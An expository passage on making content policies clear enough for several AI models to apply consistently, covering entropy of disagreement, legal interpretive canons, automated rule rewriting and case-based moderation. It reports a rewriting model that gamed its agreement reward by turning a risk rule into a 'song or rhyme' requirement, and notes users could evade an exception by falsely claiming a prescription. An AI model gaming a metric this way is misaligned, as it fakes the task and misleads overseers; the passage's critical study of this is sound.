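When interpreters disagree about a longer policy, the company also has to find out which clause caused the disagreement. It can ask each interpreter to quote the words it relied on. Majumdar, Paul and colleagues did this with posts from the social network Bluesky in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026). One post attacked a government and added "Kill it with fire!" Gemma 4 allowed it and quoted an exception for harsh political criticism, while Qwen3.5 flagged it and quoted the ban on inciting violence. The policy therefore has to specify whether the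 exception or the ban prevails. But the models chose their quotations after deciding, so the quoted words may not be the real reason for the decision.

On the 80 replies set aside, the five interpreters were unanimous on 24 under the old clause and 66 under the new one. The author reads those 66 and rejects the decision in eight. In one, a user whose doctor prescribed 2,400 mg of ibuprofen a day asks whether to take it with food, and the chatbot answers that the prescribed amount is best taken with meals. All five interpreters flag this harmless reply under the new clause because the amount exceeds the package limit, although most passed it under the old one. The author adds an exception for prescribed amounts and starts another round, which needs fresh test cases because the author has now used the 80 to revise the clause.

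Rewriting a clause can also change the scores. Suppose the company's main model scored replies like the first one in the table at about 0.6 under the old clause and scores them at 0.95 under the new one. With a cutoff of 0.7, the system begins to withhold all of them, even though the cutoff is the same. The old reference labels are also out of date. A physician had labeled the first reply in the table "permitted", but the new clause forbids it. The company has to relabel the affected replies, refit the recalibration and choose the cutoff again.

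Majumdar and colleagues used a similar loop to label their own test set. Two of them judged 100 posts separately, discussed every disagreement, and wrote a codebook with decision rules for cases such as artistic nudity and figurative threats. They then disagreed on 31 of 1,000 random posts, settled 21 of these by discussion, and refined the codebook again. On two harder sets of 1,000 posts, they still disagreed on 120 and 163 posts, mostly about rudeness, intolerance and threats.

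### Rules that divide the models

In their main test, He and colleagues had five openly available models judge whether chatbot replies complied with each of the 56 rules. They measured disagreement by entropy. If *p* is the share of interpreters who say that a reply complies,

entropy = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*).

Entropy is 0 when all five agree, 0.72 when they split four to one and 0.97 when they split three to two. The DELTA score described earlier gives similar values: 0, 0.64 and 0.96.

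For 20 of the rules, at least one model dissented on more than half of the replies, and for two of those rules the figure was above 85%. One of the two requires a reply to "clearly recognize" a right to equality and fair treatment, and the other requires it to indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit. A reply that converts a recipe to metric units does neither. Because the models could answer only yes or no, they had to either apply the rule literally and find that the recipe breaks it, or treat the rule as irrelevant. This probably explains much of the disagreement, and the remedy would be to state when the rule applies rather than to define "equality" better.

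### Instructions for reading the rules

Courts limit differences in interpretation with canons, which are general maxims for reading legal texts. He et al. turned legal canons and theories into twelve instructions and added them, one at a time, to the prompts for the five most divisive rules. The table shows average entropy over 5,000 replies with no instruction and with each of four of the twelve. The "narrow" instruction is to keep to the ordinary meaning of the words, and the "broad" one is to serve the rule's purpose. "Complete list" means treating anything the rule does not mention as deliberately left out, and "no spare words" means assuming that every word adds something.

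| Instruction | Equality | Assumptions about the user | Caution | Humanity's benefit | Human control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.76 | 0.64 |
| Narrow | 0.79 | 0.47 | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| Broad | 0.75 | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.66 |
| Complete list | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.43 |
| No spare words | 0.60 | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.45 |

Most instructions helped, but the best one differed from rule to rule. The broad reading reduced disagreement about assumptions more than the other three instructions did, but slightly increased disagreement about human control. Even the best results left a lot of disagreement, since five models would average 0.40 if they split four to one on more than half of the replies.

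An instruction on how to read a rule also changes the decisions. Without one, the models usually followed the broad reading when the narrow and broad readings led to opposite answers. A company that picks whichever instruction produces the most agreement may therefore unintentionally make its policy stricter or more lenient. It should choose the reading it wants before measuring agreement.

### Letting a model rewrite the rule

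He and colleagues also automated the rewriting. One model judged replies under all twelve instructions, which stood in for twelve readers. A second, smaller model proposed new versions of a rule, and training rewarded it with

0.8 × (1 − average entropy) + 0.2 × (1 − edit distance),

where edit distance measures how far the characters of the new text differ from the old. The researchers tried this on the five rules that most divided the twelve readings. These are their preferred rewrites, shortened, with the entropy on 5,000 replies not used for the rewriting:

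| Original: the reply must ... | Rewrite: the reply must ... | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| discourage and oppose torture and slavery | not promote or condone them | 0.265 | 0.027 |
| respect everyone's privacy and property | not infringe upon them | 0.345 | 0.096 |
| respect freedom of thought and religion | not contain content that violates it | 0.317 | 0.051 |
| minimize overall threats to humanity | prioritize actions that reduce global risks | 0.413 | 0.033 |
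| minimize long-term risks for humanity | prioritize actions that reduce those risks | 0.337 | 0.016 |

The reductions are large, but one model reading a rule in twelve ways is a poor substitute for different models. The clearest example is the equality rule, which divided the five models more than any other rule but was the most stable of all 56 when a single model read it in twelve ways. The five models already agreed unanimously on 76% of replies under the torture rule and 79% under the freedom rule, so there was less disagreement between them to remove. A company should test its rewrites on interpreters from several developers, as in the medical example.

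### Agreement bought by changing the rule

Three of the five rewrites replace a duty with a prohibition. Taken literally, the original torture rule requires every reply to oppose torture, even the one about the recipe. The rewrite only forbids promoting torture, so the recipe complies under any reading. (The paper's discussion reverses this change, but its list of rules gives "discourage and oppose" as the original.) The readings now agree mainly because the rule is less strict. Entropy can't be used to distinguish this from real clarification, since it is zero whether every reply satisfies a rule or every reply breaks it.

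The edit-distance term does little to prevent changes in meaning, because deleting "not" from a prohibition reverses its meaning but changes only four characters, including a space. He and colleagues therefore asked seven people whether each rewrite had substantially changed the meaning. A majority accepted all five rewrites in the table, though the torture rewrite averaged only 0.43 on a scale from −1 for "changed" to 1 for "preserved".

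Another method, which used prompts instead of training, failed this check on four of the five rules. It gave the rewriting model three hard cases, had it write ten candidates per round, and kept the candidate with the lowest entropy. It rewrote the rule about long-term risks as a requirement to include at least one original "song or rhyme" that teaches positive behavior. Agreement was presumably high, because any reader can tell whether a reply contains a song.

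Such rewrites are defensible because the old text often had no settled meaning to preserve. If careful readers disagree about whether a recipe must oppose torture, any clear version will contradict some of their readings, and the policy's author probably never wanted recipes to mention torture. A change of meaning is a defect only when it produces decisions that the author rejects. The company can test for this with anchor cases. Before the rewriting starts, the author fixes the correct decision on, say, 50 replies, and the company discards any rewrite that gets one of them wrong, however much agreement it produces. The reply about the prescribed ibuprofen would have been a good anchor case. A rewrite that passes can still be wrong on cases that nobody thought to include, and He and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not guarantee a match with the rule-maker's intent.

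### What worked examples add

Drafters often try to clarify a policy by adding rules for borderline cases and a few worked examples. *Not Self-Decidable* (Rhodes, 2026) tested this on a related task. Four models classified single requirements from longer rules as either checkable by computer code or needing judgment. For example, code can check whether a company keeps logs for 24 months, but not whether a disclosure is adequate.

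Rhodes compared the original instructions with two other versions. One restated them as a procedure, and the other added a four-step procedure, five boundary rules and eight worked examples. A requirement counts as contested if the four models did not all give the same answer. FINRA oversees US brokerage firms.

| Source of the requirements | Original | Reworded | With boundary rules and examples |
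|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 65% | 59% | 34% |
| FINRA guidance | 52% | 55% | 32% |
| A credit agent's own rules | 33% | 40% | 33% |

Rewording alone had no consistent effect. The boundary rules and examples cut the share of contested requirements by 30.9 percentage points for the EU AI Act and 19.6 for FINRA. The share didn't change for the credit agent's rules, because 12 requirements became contested and 12 others stopped being contested.

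The new agreement was often wrong. On the two regulatory sources, 71 requirements went from contested to unanimous, but the unanimous answer was correct for only 57.7% of them. Where the models had agreed without the extra text, they were right 88.8% of the time. The 71 requirements were harder, so a fairer comparison is the majority answer on the same 71 under the original instructions. That was right 49.3% of the time, so the additions helped a little, but always answering "code can check it" would have been right 74.6% of the time. In 29 of the 30 errors, the models answered "needs judgment" for a requirement that code could check, so the extra text seems to have made them default to that answer whenever they were unsure.

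Rhodes then replaced the eight examples with eight different, equally correct ones and left the rest of the instructions unchanged. Accuracy on the newly unanimous requirements was now 75.9%. Some of the difference may arise because the two sets settled slightly different requirements, and a language model had supplied the reference labels. Still, the choice of examples clearly mattered, and nobody could have predicted the difference from reading the boundary rules. A company that adds examples to its policy should write two sets and compare the decisions, because the policy has not settled any case where the decision depends on which set the interpreter saw.

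### Written rules or past decisions

A company can also rely more on past decisions and less on written rules, as common-law courts do. Majumdar and colleagues compared the two approaches on Bluesky posts. Their written policy combined short definitions of the labels (242 words), the platform's principles (1,574 words) and detailed rules with exceptions (1,198 words). Adding the detailed rules roughly halved how often models flagged posts and raised F1 by up to 25%. One added exception allows crude language about a situation rather than a person.

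In the other approach, models saw the short definitions and ten past decisions for each label. The table compares the full policy with typical examples on 1,000 random posts. Typical examples are those closest to the average post with the same label.

| Model | Full policy: precision | Full policy: recall | Full policy: F1 | Examples: precision | Examples: recall | Examples: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
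| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 55% | 67% | 60% | 53% | 67% | 59% |
| Gemma 4 | 42% | 67% | 52% | 31% | 92% | 47% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 31% | 58% | 41% | 27% | 88% | 42% |

The F1 scores are close, but examples made Gemma and GPT stricter. These figures imply that Gemma flagged about 38 posts under the full policy and 71 with examples. With examples, it caught six more violations but raised 27 more false alarms. Gemma still did better with examples on the separation measure used earlier, at about 3.0 against 2.4. But only about 25 of the posts were violations, so one post moves recall by four points and the difference could be chance.

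The choice of examples had a larger effect. When the researchers replaced the typical examples with the past decisions most similar to each post, some models flagged about twice as many posts. Gemma 3 went from flagging 28% to 55% and Llama 4 from 23% to 49%, while people flagged between 2% and 3%. The prompt contained ten similar posts for every kind of violation but only ten safe posts in total, which probably made almost anything look like a violation. The examples also passed on some mistakes from Bluesky's moderation service, which had made the past decisions. The researchers disagreed with 16% of a sample of its flags.

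Examples were also expensive. Using GPT-5.6 to judge all 4,000 test posts cost about $63 under the full policy and about $2,000 with typical examples.

Lu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Case as Judge*, remove the policy text from the decision altogether. Their system, built at the Chinese social network Xiaohongshu, summarizes a post and finds the 16 most similar cases in a library of past decisions. It then gives the post the most common label among the cases that are similar enough. If none are, it sends the post to a person. When the policy changes, moderators relabel the affected cases, and nobody retrains a model or edits a prompt.

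The researchers collected 50,000 posts about conflict between men and women, which moderators had sorted into four levels of risk. They drew the library from 40,000 of these posts and tested the system on 5,000 others. They then added four exemptions, such as one for purely legal information. Together, the exemptions changed the correct label of 10,000 of the 50,000 posts. The figures below are averages over the four levels.

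| Method | Before: precision | Before: recall | After: precision | After: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voting by past cases | 84.6% | 83.9% | 82.9% | 82.8% |
| Fine-tuned model | 77.2% | 76.6% | 65.1% | 65.6% |
| Model that reads only the policy | 49.8% | 49.8% | 45.9% | 46.1% |

The voting system, which used past cases, did better even before the change. Its larger lead afterward is less impressive because its library had updated labels. Lu and colleagues avoided retraining, but someone still had to apply the four exemptions to thousands of cases. The model that read only the policy needed no relabeling but was right only about half the time, which suggests that the text left out much of what the moderators were enforcing.

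The library has to be large and balanced across labels, with few near-duplicates. With label proportions held constant, the average F1 was 64.0% with 1,000 cases, 72.3% with 5,000 and 83.8% with 40,000. It fell to 69.3% when the most common label had eight times as many cases as the rarest, and to 69.5% when three quarters of the cases had near-duplicates. To maintain quality, the researchers accept a batch of new cases only if reviewers agree with at least 95% of the labels in a sample.

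A platform with tens of thousands of reviewed decisions on one subject can reasonably decide new cases by a vote among them. The medical company has few such decisions, and its users could not learn from 40,000 cases what the chatbot may tell them. It is better off with a written clause. It can use its past decisions to test the clause and to illustrate the points that readers most often get wrong.

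### Finding weak clauses before they cause trouble

The loop needs cases, which a new policy doesn't have. The clarity scores that Andy Hall and Elliot Paschal tested on prediction-market contracts are relevant here. These contracts pay out if a stated event happens, so unclear wording can lead to a dispute over money.

The 75% given earlier for these scores is an AUC ("area under the curve"). It is the probability that a randomly chosen disputed contract has a worse clarity score than a randomly chosen undisputed one, with ties counting as half. Random scores have an AUC of 0.5, and perfect scores have an AUC of 1. Like the ranking measures discussed earlier, AUC doesn't depend on how common disputes are or on the cutoff.

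An AUC of 0.75 is useful for choosing what to reread first. If 20 of 1,000 contracts will end in dispute and the scores follow the bell-curve model, the 100 contracts with the worst scores will include about seven of the 20. A drafter who rereads only those 100 will find contracts headed for dispute at more than three times the base rate but will miss most of them. A low score also doesn't show that rewriting the contract would prevent a dispute. Some events may be hard to define in any words, and large sums may attract disputes even when the contract is fairly clear.

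### The price of precision

The new medical clause is clearer than the old one, but it has wrongly forbidden some replies and wrongly permitted others. Before the author added the exception, it forbade harmless replies about prescribed doses. It also permits a reply that tells a user with chest pain to try breathing exercises, because the reply doesn't advise exceeding a package limit or stopping a medicine. All five interpreters would have flagged this reply under the old clause but would pass it under the new one.

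The author can fix this by keeping the old sentence and adding the specific rules after the words "in particular". Interpreters then rely on the vague word "harmful" only for replies the list doesn't cover, so they will disagree about fewer replies. The policy should also state that the list is incomplete. Otherwise, some interpreters may treat anything the list omits as permitted, as He and colleagues told their models to do with the "complete list" instruction.

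Each round of redrafting tends to lengthen the policy. By Majumdar and colleagues' count, Bluesky's policy has about 3,000 words and Meta's about 26,000. The detailed Bluesky rules improved decisions, so length is not always a problem. But SafePyramid showed that models that handle one rule and its exception well can lose track of exceptions spread over a long document. Majumdar and colleagues also asked two models to quote the rules behind their decisions on 1,000 posts that Bluesky had moderated, and 40% of the 177 rules were never quoted by either model. Some of those rules may matter for rare cases, so the company shouldn't delete them on this evidence alone. But a new sentence should settle a disagreement that occurs often, or one where a mistake would be serious.

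Precise text is also easier to evade. Under a policy against "harmful medical advice", a user who wants the chatbot to approve a dangerous dose can't know exactly what to say. Once the policy has an exception for prescribed amounts, the user only has to claim a prescription. The author could limit the exception to amounts that doctors actually prescribe, which protects against the worst doses but requires another list. Agreement tests won't reveal this weakness, because all five interpreters would correctly apply the exception and pass the reply. The company should have someone try to abuse each exception before adopting it.
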